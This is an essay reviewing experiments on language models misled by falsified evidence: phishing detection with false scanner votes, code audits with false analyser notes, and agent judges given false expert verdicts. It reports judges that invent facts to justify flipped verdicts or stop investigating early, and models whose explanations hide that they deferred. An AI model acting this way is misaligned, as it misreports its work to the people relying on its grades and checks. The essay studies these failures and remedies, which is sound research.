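Whether GPT-4o gave the votes too much weight depends on how often such votes are wrong. VirusTotal's scanners miss many new phishing sites. For *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal* (2019), Peng, Yang and colleagues built 36 simple phishing sites, half imitating PayPal and half imitating the IRS, the US tax authority. Only 15 of the 68 scanners detected any of the sites, and the best scanners detected 26 of the 36.

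During the first week, at least ten scanners on VirusTotal flagged each PayPal site, but none flagged an IRS site. VirusTotal updated its records only when someone submitted the link for a second scan, so a user who looked up a PayPal site after the first scan would have seen no malicious votes, even though several scanners had already detected it.

The delay also appears in a much larger dataset. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports on Phishing* (Choo, Nabeel and colleagues, 2023) covers reports on 1.58 billion links that at least one scanner had flagged between July 2019 and January 2022. Scanners often did poorly when a link first appeared and did best around the fifth day. According to the study's 2022 preprint, 37.5% of the scanners never reached an F1 score of 0.5 on phishing links. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, so these scanners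 missed most phishing links, raised many false alarms, or both.

Some malicious sites escape detection for much longer. *MANTIS* (2025) describes a system for finding malicious web domains early, and reports that after 60 days, 17.7% of the domains it found had still not been flagged by any scanner. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one phishing link and looks for the rest of the campaign. It found 77,391 new links, nearly 20% of which were not flagged by any scanner. Both figures may somewhat overestimate missed attacks, because the systems may have mistaken some harmless sites for malicious ones.

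False alarms tend to involve few malicious votes. *DomainHarvester* (2024), a study of trustworthy but rarely visited websites, found that when one malicious vote counted as an alarm, more than 80% of false alarms were sites flagged only by one or more of the same three scanners. Most false alarms therefore had at most three malicious votes. VirusTotal's *False Positive Contacts*, a help page about mistaken detections, warns that even 5 malicious votes out of 60 do not automatically mean a site is bad, and that zero does not always mean it is good.

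Every simulated false alarm had at least six malicious votes and no harmless ones. A real false alarm would more often show one or two malicious votes alongside dozens of harmless ones. Desolda and colleagues never gave GPT-4o a report with both kinds of vote, so their results don't show whether it would ignore one scanner's malicious vote when the others disagreed.

The votes are not independent either. Choo and colleagues found that 27% of the scanners that detect phishing links were highly correlated in which links they flagged, and they advise giving less weight to votes from correlated scanners. GPT-4o's identical response to 6 and 25 votes is therefore easier to defend, at least for labels, since six votes may already justify a flag.

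### Whether the model should have deferred

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much six malicious votes should count. According to *MANTIS*, at least five scanners flagged 47.7% of about 1,000 malicious domains when they were first scanned. Suppose that one honest site in 1,000 gets at least five malicious votes, a figure made up for this example. The likelihood ratio is then about 480. If an email's text alone suggests a 2% chance of phishing, the votes raise that chance to about 91%.

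If one honest site in 100 got six or more malicious votes, the likelihood ratio would be 48 and the probability of phishing would rise only to about 49%. That would still justify a flag if a missed phishing email did 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. By this standard, it was usually reasonable for GPT-4o to flag an honest email with that many malicious votes. It had no feedback or record of the scanners' performance, and because it judged each email separately, it could not detect that the votes repeatedly contradicted the text.

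The lack of exceptions is harder to justify. If an email's text put the chance of phishing at one in 1,000, a report with malicious votes would raise it to only about 32% with the higher likelihood ratio and 5% with the lower one. Some of the 2,000 honest emails must have been more obviously innocent than others, yet GPT-4o labelled practically all of them as phishing. Their text seems to have had almost no influence on the label once a report contained malicious votes. A user who weighed both sources would probably have cleared at least some of the emails, unless they were very worried about missing an attack.

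The empty report is better evidence of over-trust. Every email had the same report, so within the experiment it contained no information. GPT-4o could not detect this, but established legitimate sites normally have some harmless votes, so if anything, the report should probably have made the model more likely to classify an email as phishing.

A lack of malicious votes is reassuring when a link has been around for a while, which is the best defence of GPT-4o's response. If scanners eventually flag about 82% of malicious sites and hardly any honest ones, the likelihood ratio for a report without malicious votes is about 0.18. Such a report would lower a 60% chance that an email is phishing to about 21%. It would be a mistake to apply the same reasoning to a link that scanners have only just seen. VirusTotal's reports include the date when a link first appeared, as Choo and colleagues describe,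 but APOLLO's prompt leaves it out. Including it would let the model tell whether the scanners have had time to react.

People who design security software can make the same mistake that GPT-4o appears to make. *SecureScan* (2026) describes a detector that sends uncertain cases to VirusTotal and downgrades them to "safe (verified)" if no scanner flags them. This fixed rule would clear a phishing link that the detector was uncertain about in the hours before scanners recognised it.

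The experiment does not directly show whether realistic reports would help GPT-4o, because each false-data condition gave wrong data for every email. The two-step rule in GPT-4o's labels allows an estimate. If one in 1,000 honest sites and half of the phishing sites have at least six malicious votes, and all other sites have none, GPT-4o would make about 110 mistakes on the 4,000 emails, roughly as many as without data. It would flag about 6 honest emails and miss about 104 phishing ones. If scanners had already caught 80% of the phishing sites, it would make about 48 mistakes. On these assumptions, the reports would help with older links but do little good during the first days of an attack, when a user most needs help.

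### Evidence from newer models

The *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* accepted the APOLLO paper, by Desolda and colleagues, in October 2024. Its abstract gives GPT-4o's accuracy as 97% alone and 99% with third-party data. It does not mention the empty or false reports, so someone who read only the abstract would conclude that third-party data simply improves the model.

Desolda and colleagues suggested testing other models with external data about links, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of their false-vote test on a model from 2025 or 2026. More recent phishing experiments cover only parts of the problem. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, tested seven models on 19,131 phishing websites and 243 legitimate ones, using web addresses, page code and screenshots but no scanner votes. When the models also had to name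 the company that a site imitated, combining inputs did not consistently help and sometimes made them worse. Text from web addresses and page code could mislead them, which shows that extra information can do harm even when nobody has falsified it.

Ji and Kim also recorded uncertain answers separately, which APOLLO's two labels do not allow. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 caught 93.9% of the phishing sites and flagged only 2.9% of the legitimate ones, but it was uncertain about another 22.2% of the legitimate ones. In a test with false votes, an "uncertain" option would help show whether a model had detected a conflict between the votes and the text. With only two labels, a model that detected the conflict could indicate it only through the probability.

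A November 2026 experiment avoids the possible confusion between two kinds of confidence. In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked three language models, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for a label and their confidence in it, then calculated the probability of phishing from the two. For example, if a model is 95% confident that an email is legitimate, the calculated probability of phishing is 5%. The label and the probability cannot contradict each other as long as confidence stays above 50%.

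The models in that experiment received only the sender, the subject line and a few summary fields, such as the number of spelling errors and whether there was a link. They did not see the full emails or any scanner votes. The most accurate system, a specialised decision model called Jev 1.13, caught 725 of 740 phishing emails but also flagged 290 of 760 legitimate ones. These figures are not comparable with GPT-4o's results on full emails. Repeating the APOLLO test with a current model would require full emails, reports that are wrong for only some of the emails, and reports in which a few scanners vote malicious and many vote harmless.

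## Models auditing code with false notes from an analysis tool

A model auditing code can often check a tool's notes by reading the code, whereas GPT-4o could not check the scanner votes it received, because an email doesn't show how many scanners have flagged its link. Liu and Gao tested whether models check the notes or simply accept them. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven configurations of models from four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI.

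### Code before and after a fix

The code came from PrimeVul, the dataset behind *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024). Part of the dataset pairs a function (a named block of a program) that has a security flaw with the same function after programmers fixed it. The two versions are often nearly identical, so an auditor who reacts only to the general look of the code will flag both or clear both and get one wrong. Liu and Gao's main set had 187 pairs in C and C++ from 60 projects, with no function longer than 150 lines.

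They wrote their own static analyser so they would know which notes were true. For each risky operation, such as reading an array element by index, the analyser's notes list the conditions that the code guarantees before the operation runs ("holds here") and anything important that the function does not guarantee ("concern"). The model receives the function, up to twelve notes and an instruction to reason step by step, then gives a verdict of vulnerable or safe.

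One pair comes from the multimedia project gpac. The function uses a number called pps_id to choose a position in an array. The vulnerable version does not reject negative numbers, which could make the program access memory outside the array. The patched version rejects anything below 0 or above 255 on line 11. False notes for this pair would work as follows:

- A false all-clear accompanies the vulnerable version. According to the note, line 12 checks that pps_id is not negative, but line 12 only exits the function.
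- A false alarm accompanies the patched version. It warns that pps_id could be negative and leaves out the check on line 11.

Liu and Gao tested six conditions. Not every function had suitable notes for each one.

| Notes the model received | Version of the function | Number of functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both | 374 |
| All true notes | Both | 374 |
| True notes about the operations that the fix affects | Both | 189 |
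| True notes with concerns about other operations | Both | 183 |
| False all-clears | Vulnerable | 83 |
| False alarms | Patched | 97 |

The main comparisons are between false notes and true notes about the same operations in the same function. This keeps the number and position of the notes roughly constant, so a change in the verdict should be due to their content.

### What true and false notes did

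True notes did not significantly improve the accuracy of deepseek-chat, a DeepSeek model running without a separate reasoning stage. Giving it all the notes raised accuracy by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to +7). Giving it only the notes about operations that mattered raised accuracy by 6 points, and notes about other operations added nothing. The model may already have been able to infer what the notes contained. In a preliminary test on short Python programs, it made 337 statements about program structure, and none was wrong.

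False notes had a larger effect, which depended on their direction. The table gives results for the first four configurations. Each pair of figures shows the result with true notes, then with false notes. The last two columns show how often the model's answer disputed a false note, according to an automatic search for phrases such as "false positive".

| Model | Vulnerable functions found | Patched functions cleared | False all-clears disputed | False alarms disputed |
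|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75%, 64% | 67%, 79% | 28% | 80% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87%, 90% | 37%, 55% | 14% | 49% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97%, 83% | 29%, 32% | 7% | 26% |
| qwen-plus | 88%, 87% | 31%, 39% | 45% | 36% |

With false all-clears, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had found with true notes, and the reverse happened for one (p = 0.012). Detection dropped similarly for deepseek-v4-pro, but the drop was not significant because the model judged only 29 of these functions. False all-clears did not mislead deepseek-flash with reasoning or qwen-plus.

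False alarms improved deepseek-chat's performance. With them, it cleared eight more patched functions and still cleared every one it had cleared without them. The alarm directed the model to an operation, and the model then found the check that was supposed to be missing. In a typical answer, it quoted the check and concluded that the note "appears to be a false positive". True notes that only listed the check led the model to clear fewer functions than false alarms did.

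The drop from 75% to 64% probably overstates the harm from believing a false all-clear. On a vulnerable function, the false notes replace a correct warning about the flaw, so some of the ten missed functions may reflect the loss of that warning. On a similar set of vulnerable functions, true notes raised deepseek-chat's detection rate by about 6 percentage points over no notes. If the same applies here, it would have found about 69% without notes, and the false all-clears lowered that by roughly 5 points.

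Another result also raises doubts about how much of the drop in detection the false lines caused. When Liu and Gao deleted every "holds here" line from the notes, including the false ones, deepseek-chat found no more of the vulnerable functions. If the false lines had caused the whole drop, removing them should have reversed it. However, the deletion also removed true guarantees, which lowered recall by 10 points when the notes were true. That harm may have cancelled out the benefit of removing the false lines.

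### Whether the models checked the notes

The automatic search missed some disputes, so Liu and Gao had two language models label a sample of 80 answers, and one of the researchers checked 20 of them. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimated that the auditing models rejected 70% to 81% of false alarms but only 43% to 50% of false all-clears. The auditing models often repeated a false all-clear as fact and moved on to another operation.

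Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm gives the model something to look for, while an all-clear gives it a reason to stop looking. Chen's phishing experiments suggested much the same about people. A simpler possibility is that false all-clears are just harder to refute. The model can refute a false alarm by finding one check, but to refute a false all-clear it may have to establish that no adequate check exists anywhere.

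To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers gave deepseek-chat the claims again in a separate call and asked only whether the code confirmed each one. The model refuted 76% of the false all-clears and 79% of the false alarms, but only 2% of the true guarantees. It could therefore recognise most false all-clears when asked, although it often failed to do so during an audit.

Difficulty still seems to matter somewhat. A function can come with several false claims, and a single one that the model fails to refute may be enough to mislead it. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, deepseek-chat refuted every false claim for 48 of the patched functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

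In the same test, the model also refuted 45% of the true concerns, so some of its success with false alarms may come from a general tendency to dismiss warnings. That tendency would be dangerous in a system that uses a model to filter an analyser's warnings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), which describes such a system for kernel code, found that giving the final decision back to the language model made the system miss real bugs.

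In one version of the audit, Liu and Gao printed the text of each cited line next to the note. For example, a false note that line 12 contained a check would appear beside the text of line 12, which contained none. Detection did not improve, so a failure to look does not explain everything either. This resembles the people in Parasuraman and Manzey's account who look at the right instrument without taking in the reading. When a model receives the code and the notes together, asking it to judge the claim seems to matter more than putting the evidence nearby.

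A model may also check a note and then not use what it finds. qwen-plus gave the right verdict in 35 of the 37 cases where it disputed a false all-clear, but it still called the patched function vulnerable in 14 of the 35 cases where it disputed a false alarm. It may have found something else suspicious in those functions, since it flagged most functions anyway.

The prompt described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", which gave the models some reason to trust the notes and skip the checks. That could explain a general willingness to accept the notes, but not why most models disputed alarms much more often than all-clears, because the description applied to both.

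### Measuring the pull of a false note

Accuracy alone can hide a model's deference to the notes if the model flags most functions as vulnerable. With true notes, qwen-plus flagged 77% of them. It found most of the vulnerable functions whatever the notes contained, so it seemed unaffected by false all-clears. It also cleared only 31% of the patched functions, which left few correct verdicts for false alarms to overturn.

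Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, show how much this habit can distort ordinary scores. They tested seven models on six sets of paired functions. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions (rank correlation 0.86), but hardly at all with the share it judged correctly (0.16). On the largest set, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest F1, 0.67, but it flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and judged only 11% of pairs correctly. Flagging every function would also give an F1 of 0.67.

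Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moves verdicts towards its own claim:

all-clear shift = P(safe verdict with false all-clears) − P(safe verdict with true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable verdict with false alarms) − P(vulnerable verdict with true notes)

asymmetry = all-clear shift − alarm shift

They calculate the all-clear shift on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on patched ones. A shift is positive if verdicts move towards the false note and negative if they move away from it. For deepseek-chat, the all-clear shift is about +0.08. This is smaller than the 11-point fall in detection because two of the ten lost functions received no verdict. The alarm shift is −0.12 because the model called fewer patched functions vulnerable after a false alarm. The asymmetry is therefore about +0.20.

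When every answer contains a verdict, the all-clear shift is the fall in recall and the alarm shift is the fall in specificity. The measure therefore uses the same verdicts as the accuracy figures, but it also tests the rival explanation that notes merely make a model more or less willing to flag code. If false all-clears moved 10% of verdicts towards safe and false alarms moved 10% towards vulnerable, the asymmetry would be zero.

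Vaguer cues do seem to work like that. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, told eight models that an automated analysis had marked a function as safe or vulnerable, without giving a reason. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, recall was 28 points higher after "vulnerable" than after "safe", and the false-alarm rate was 32 points higher. With GPT-5.2, both rates were about 10 points lower after "vulnerable". Across all the paper's cues, including descriptions of the code's author and different wordings of the task, the two rates changed by almost the same amount. A bare verdict cites no line for a model to check, which may be why its direction made less difference than it did with Liu and Gao's notes.

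The new measure still partly depends on how readily a model flags code. If a model already flags almost every patched function, a false alarm can hardly increase that share but can still reduce it. This makes a negative alarm shift, and so a positive asymmetry, more likely. Liu and Gao acknowledge that the size of the asymmetry depends on how far a model's flagging rates can rise or fall.

### Seven more models

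Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, which had a mean asymmetry of +0.13. They then predicted in writing that the asymmetry would be positive on average for seven models they had not yet run. They fixed the data and the analysis in advance and recorded a digital fingerprint of the plan. However, they published both the plan and the fingerprint only after collecting the data, and no outside party recorded the plan's date. Readers can use the fingerprint to check that the file has not changed since publication, but they have to take the researchers' word that the plan was written before the data were collected.

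The prediction held. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24). On average, false all-clears moved verdicts towards safe by 0.11, and false alarms moved them away from vulnerable by 0.06. Six of the seven models had a positive asymmetry, and the interval excluded zero for five of them.

Four of the new models detected significantly fewer vulnerable functions when given false all-clears. Detection fell by 19 points for both Zhipu's glm-5.2 and Moonshot's kimi-k3, 14 for Alibaba's qwen3.7-flash and 13 for its qwen3.7-max. It did not fall significantly for qwen3.7-plus, deepseek-v4.1-flash or kimi-k2.6. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

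The exception to the asymmetry was kimi-k2.6, which called 79% of functions vulnerable with true notes. Neither kind of false note changed its verdicts much, and it disputed both at similar rates. Flagging most functions therefore does not automatically produce a positive asymmetry, even though it leaves more room for verdicts to shift away from "vulnerable" than toward it.

Some apparent differences between models may come from the choice of functions. In a later test on 141 new vulnerable functions, false all-clears reduced qwen-plus's detection from 89% to 78%, although they had hardly affected it in the main set. In the same test, deepseek-chat's detection fell by 6 points, which was not significant. When Liu and Gao combined the sets they had run each model on, both models' detection fell by 8 points. They had not planned this calculation, but it uses more functions and probably better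 reflects the typical effect than the 11-point fall from the main set alone.

### Trying to make models check

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table shows how each changed the share of vulnerable functions found when the notes contained false all-clears. All but the last row are for deepseek-chat.

| Change to the audit | Functions tested | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|
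| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | Main set | +11 points |
| Reword guarantees as claims to verify | Main set | +18 points |
| Reword guarantees as claims to verify | Held-out set | +8 points, not significant |
| Print each cited line next to the note | Main set | No effect |
| Remove all guarantees | Main set | No effect |
| Judge the code first, then see the notes | Development set | +5 points |
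| Check notes separately and remove refuted ones | Development set | +6 points |
| Check notes separately and show refuted ones | Development set | +13 points |
| Judge first, then see separately checked notes | Development set | +6 points |
| Check notes separately and show refuted ones | Final test | +12 points |
| Check notes separately and show refuted ones (qwen-plus) | Final test | +6 points, not significant |

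When the rewording replaced "holds here" with "to verify: the tool reports", detection rose from 64% to 82% on 83 functions (p = 0.001 after correction for testing four remedies). But Liu and Gao had used the same functions to pick this remedy as the best of the four. On 66 new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, a difference that could easily be chance.

After this failure, they compared further remedies on a separate development set, chose one and ran it once on 300 unseen pairs. The remedy starts with a call in which the model checks each of the tool's claims against the code and quotes the line that confirms or refutes it. The audit prompt then includes the notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicts. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar procedure, but there the model checks its own draft instead of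 a tool's claims. It plans questions about the draft, answers them and then revises the draft.

In the final test, the procedure raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% when notes wrongly cleared vulnerable code (p = 0.002). The model found 23 vulnerable functions that it had previously missed, and missed six that it had previously found. The number of its answers that disputed a note rose from 56 to 114 out of 141. Qwen-plus's detection rate rose from 78% to 84%, which was not significant (p = 0.13), and slightly fewer of its answers disputed a note. The confidence intervals for the two gains overlap, so the test does not establish that the procedure works better for deepseek-chat.

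The 12-point gain more than made up for the harm done by the false notes. With true notes in their ordinary form and no check, deepseek-chat found about 60% of the same functions, fewer than it found with false notes and a separate check. One likely reason is that the list of contradicted claims turns a false all-clear into a correct warning. If the list includes the claim that line 12 tests for negative numbers, that test may be missing, which is the flaw the model is supposed to find. This would also explain why silently removing the contradicted claims helped less.

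Separate checking could do harm when the analyser's warnings are correct. On the main set, deepseek-chat refuted 45% of true concerns. At that rate, many correct warnings would be listed as claims the auditor should not rely on. In the final test, deepseek-chat's accuracy with true notes did not change, but that figure combines vulnerable and patched functions, so an increase in missed flaws could have offset a decrease in false alarms. With true notes, the share of vulnerable functions that qwen-plus found fell by 5 percentage points after separate checking, though this difference was not significant.

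Making the model commit to an answer before seeing the notes did little against false all-clears, but it was the only approach that made true notes measurably more useful. When the model audited the code alone and then received all the true notes, its accuracy was 5 points higher than when it saw them from the start (p = 0.023). The order may not fully explain the gain, because the second prompt, unlike the ordinary one, included a warning that the tool "is sometimes wrong" and an instruction to keep the verdict unless a note the model had confirmed gave a concrete reason to change. Liu and Gao did not include this approach in the final test.

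The idea comes from research on people. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. Most of them had help from a simulated AI. In one design, people chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. In others, they had to wait for the suggestion or click to request it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Committing first made little difference to the radiologists in Pesapane's experiment.

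### False notes and real analysers

Real analysers make different mistakes from the ones that Liu and Gao invented. Many of the invented all-clears cite a line that plainly does not contain the supposed check. A real tool might instead report a check that exists but is too weak, or one that a program can bypass in rare circumstances. Such errors would be harder to catch, so models might defer to them more often. However, many common analysers only issue warnings. When they miss a flaw, they usually just give no warning, which may be less persuasive than an explicit guarantee.

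*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two real analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, miss insecure programs or flag safe ones when the programs are written by language models. On one set of tasks, the tools flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs. On another, where they flagged most programs, 39% to 52% of the working programs they flagged were safe.

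Their experiment also shows that models sometimes act on false alarms. Three models wrote web servers that had to accept connections from outside their own machine. Semgrep flags the setting that allows this because it can be risky. When it did, the software deleted the line and added the warning to the prompt, along with advice on how to fix the problem. The prompt instructed the models to follow the advice only if it did not conflict with the task. They still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, which left the servers unreachable.

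One of the three models was DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which had disputed 75% of the false alarms in Liu and Gao's audits. A model could refute those invented alarms by finding the supposedly missing check in the code. But Semgrep's alarm was accurate about the code, since the server did accept outside connections, and only the task description showed that this was intended. The procedure also pressured the models to comply. If a model wrote the same line again, the software deleted the whole program and made the model start over. The software could interrupt a program up to five times.

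Even so, the models did not follow every alarm. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash kept code that fetched user-supplied web addresses in 53% of the cases where Semgrep flagged it, and many of those tasks required such code. Alarms can also mislead a model that only has to give a verdict. In an experiment in *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026), a model read reports from other AI agents. When no one was at fault but there was a false alarm, it blamed an innocent party in 34% of cases in one setup and 63% in another.

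Liu and Gao's audits also cover only isolated functions. In a complete program, the code that calls a function may already have rejected dangerous values. An auditor with the whole program could read that code and run it to see whether a supposed check works. This might make false all-clears easier to expose, but the auditor would also have many more places to search, so relying on an all-clear would save it more work.

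## Models grading work after a false expert verdict

The code auditors that Liu and Gao tested could only read the functions they judged. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested models that can gather their own evidence. These models act as judges, grading the work of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). A judge receives the task and a full record of what the agent did. It can also run code, query databases and open the files the agent left behind.

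In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted the records, checked their contents and passed the work with 99% confidence. In another run, the judge's instructions included a false note saying an expert had verified that the agent failed. The judge ran similar checks and again found all 200 records in place, but it failed the work with 70% confidence, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

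### How often the note overturned a correct verdict

Brown and colleagues used four models as judges: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each judge graded about 980 pieces of work from five datasets. Three of the datasets come from the AJ-Bench benchmark and cover databases (Postgres), file organisation (Filesystem) and web research (Deep Search). The other two are Terminal-Bench 2.0, which contains command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, which contains bugs in real software. Automatic checks established whether the work had succeeded.

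Every judge graded each item three times without a note, and the majority verdict served as the control. The judge then graded the item three more times with a note in which an expert confidently asserted the opposite of that verdict. The harmful flip rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong.

| Judge | Postgres | Filesystem | Deep Search | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench | All items |
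|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 40% | 36% | 39% | 37% | 38% (287 of 747) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 10% | 27% | 18% | 3% | 11% (78 of 731) |
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 57% | 14% | 33% | 12% | 24% (169 of 707) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 29% | 6% | 14% | 36% | 28% (196 of 691) |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" matches Opus's overall rate. Rates on individual datasets vary more widely, but the highest, 77%, is based on only 47 items.

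Grading accurately without notes did not protect a model from being misled by false ones. Opus was the most accurate without notes, at 76.3%, but its accuracy would fall to 47.0%, the lowest of the four, if it received notes only when they were wrong. Sonnet's would fall from 74.7% to 66.8%. Sonnet may have had an advantage because it had produced the work in Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, and models tend to favour their own output.

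Some verdicts would have changed without any note. A judge that passed an item by two runs to one might easily fail it in three more runs. Brown and colleagues attribute every change to the note, but they would need a second set of runs without it to rule out chance. Sonnet's 3% on SWE-Bench suggests that chance changes were rare there. Chance changes matter more for a weaker note they tried, from someone who had only skimmed the work and thought it might be incomplete. That note overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the expert's.

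### Wording and source

To compare different notes, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet failed work and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and asked which ones the work contained. The notes named every kind on the list. The researchers measured a note's effect as the share of kinds Sonnet left unmarked without the note but marked with it. For example, if Sonnet marked two of seven kinds without a note and four with one, the effect would be two out of five, or 40%.

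| Property of the note | Effect on Sonnet |
|---|---|
| Asserts that the errors are present | 46% to 65% |
| Asks the judge to check for them | 22% to 24% |
| Certainty: definite, likely, apparent, possible | 62%, 41%, 35%, 22% |
| Source: domain expert | 80% |
| Source: reviewer | 69% |
| Source: none given | 62% |
| Source: automated checker | 54% |
| Source: another language model | 38% |

A note that asserted a fact had two to three times the effect of one that asked for a check. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. The expert's claim had an effect of 77% when it appeared in the judge's instructions and an effect of 34% to 43% when it appeared in the record of the agent's work.

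A finding attributed to an automated checker was about two-thirds as persuasive as one attributed to a human expert, and less persuasive than one with no named source. The comparison is imperfect because a human reviewer passed on the checker's finding. These percentages also measure how much the findings influenced the models, not how much they harmed the grading, because the work really had failed and there was no answer key for which errors it contained.

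Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, measured how often a false finding led four Claude models to abandon correct answers about medical images, though they used only 20 yes-or-no questions. Opus 5 abandoned 10 of its 13 correct answers when the finding came as a radiologist's comment, but only 1 of 13 when it came from an image-analysis tool. Haiku 4.5, from the lowest tier, abandoned more than 80% of its correct answers in both cases. The source may not explain the whole difference, because the comment appeared as ordinary text in the conversation, while a model saw the tool's finding only if it called the tool.

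In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but half of the physicians thought it came from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy about equally whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a human expert, even though radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality.

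Models without tools also give weight to the source. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), model judges most preferred answers labelled as an expert's, followed by those labelled as an ordinary person's, a language model's and an unknown author's. Sources that lack credibility can also have an effect. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that two reasoning models shifted substantially towards an answer supposedly suggested by a dog, and slightly towards one from a malicious actor trying to mislead them.

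### False verdicts of failure and success

On four of the five datasets, false verdicts of failure did more damage than false verdicts of success.

| Dataset | Correct passes that became fails | Correct fails that became passes |
|---|---|---|
| Postgres | 61% | 34% |
| Filesystem | 50% | 18% |
| Deep Search | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench | 21% | 36% |

One reason may be that a single unmet requirement can fail a piece of work. After a false verdict of failure, a judge can keep looking until some detail seems debatable, but after a false verdict of success it has to explain away any defect it finds. Brown and colleagues suggest that a false verdict of failure was harder to accept on SWE-Bench because the record often contained passing tests. The judges may also have seen some SWE-Bench problems in training.

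Liu and Gao found the opposite pattern, but their false alarms contained specific claims that a model could check against the code. The expert's verdict of failure, like the scanner votes given to GPT-4o, came with no description of a defect, so the judge had nothing specific to refute.

The direction may also depend on the judge's existing bias. The judge in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) already tended to accept answers. It became much more lenient when most of the graded examples in its prompt were acceptances, but an equally large majority of rejections made little difference.

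### Over-trust, fabrication and stopping early

Brown and colleagues compared each harmful flip with the same judge's run without the note, and sorted the flips into three patterns:

- **Over-trust:** the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it to match the note. The judge that counted all 200 records did this.
- **Hallucination:** the judge invents a fact or requirement to justify the new verdict. One confirmed that nine files were in the right folders, then failed the work on the theory that the real test would look in a different directory.
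- **Under-investigation:** the judge stops at the first sign that the note is right. In one task, an agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12. Without a note, the judge counted the real employees and rated the work 25% complete. With a false verdict of success, it never looked at the real tables and gave 95%.

Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's, while the open-weight judges' errors were more evenly spread. Over-trust resembles the behaviour of the residents who classified a case correctly but chose management that fitted the AI's wrong estimate. The evidence is stronger for the judges than for the residents, because each judge's run without the note shows what it would otherwise have decided.

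These percentages include scores for qualities such as completeness and robustness. For verdicts of success or failure alone, over-trust made up 46% of the flips across all four judges and hallucination 33%. Brown and colleagues suggest that a judge can reinterpret the evidence when the question is subjective, but has to invent something when the facts are clear.

Three language models assigned these categories by majority vote, so the figures depend on how well models classify such failures. To check them, three people independently labelled 97 flips from the verdicts of success or failure. By majority, they classified 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% as hallucination. The models agreed with them on 74%, only one percentage point more than if every flip had been labelled over-trust.

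The models' main mistake was classifying too many flips as hallucination. They put 26 in that category, compared with the people's nine. On its own, Opus 4.7 agreed with the people on 77% of cases, but DeepSeek-R1 agreed on only 34%, about the rate expected from random guessing among three categories. The paper also reports that the models recognised 53 of 59 cases of over-trust. But 73% of 97 is 71, and the figure of 59 seems to leave out the 12 cases that the models mistook for hallucination. If so, they recognised 53 of 71, or about 75% instead of 90%.

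The human labels are therefore better evidence than the models' labels that over-trust was common. Models also do badly at tracing a failure without a control run for comparison. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of systems with several AI agents in which models identified the agent at fault in at most 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%.

The category of over-trust also covers both open deference, as with the 200 records, and harsher readings of borderline facts. In one task, an agent identified a museum instrument as a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu, a kind of huqin. Without a note, the judge passed the work in two of three runs. With a false verdict of failure, it failed the work all three times on the grounds that the name was wrong. A strict human grader might have done the same.

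The judges do not always admit in their written explanations that they deferred to the expert. When the models Roy tested gave up a correct answer, they hardly ever mentioned a conflict with the false finding and usually cited the image as their reason. Opus 5 first described a patient's diaphragm as normally curved, but after the radiologist's comment it reported that the curve was lost. Someone who read only the second explanation would not know that the model had changed its answer.

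### Longer investigations and more flips

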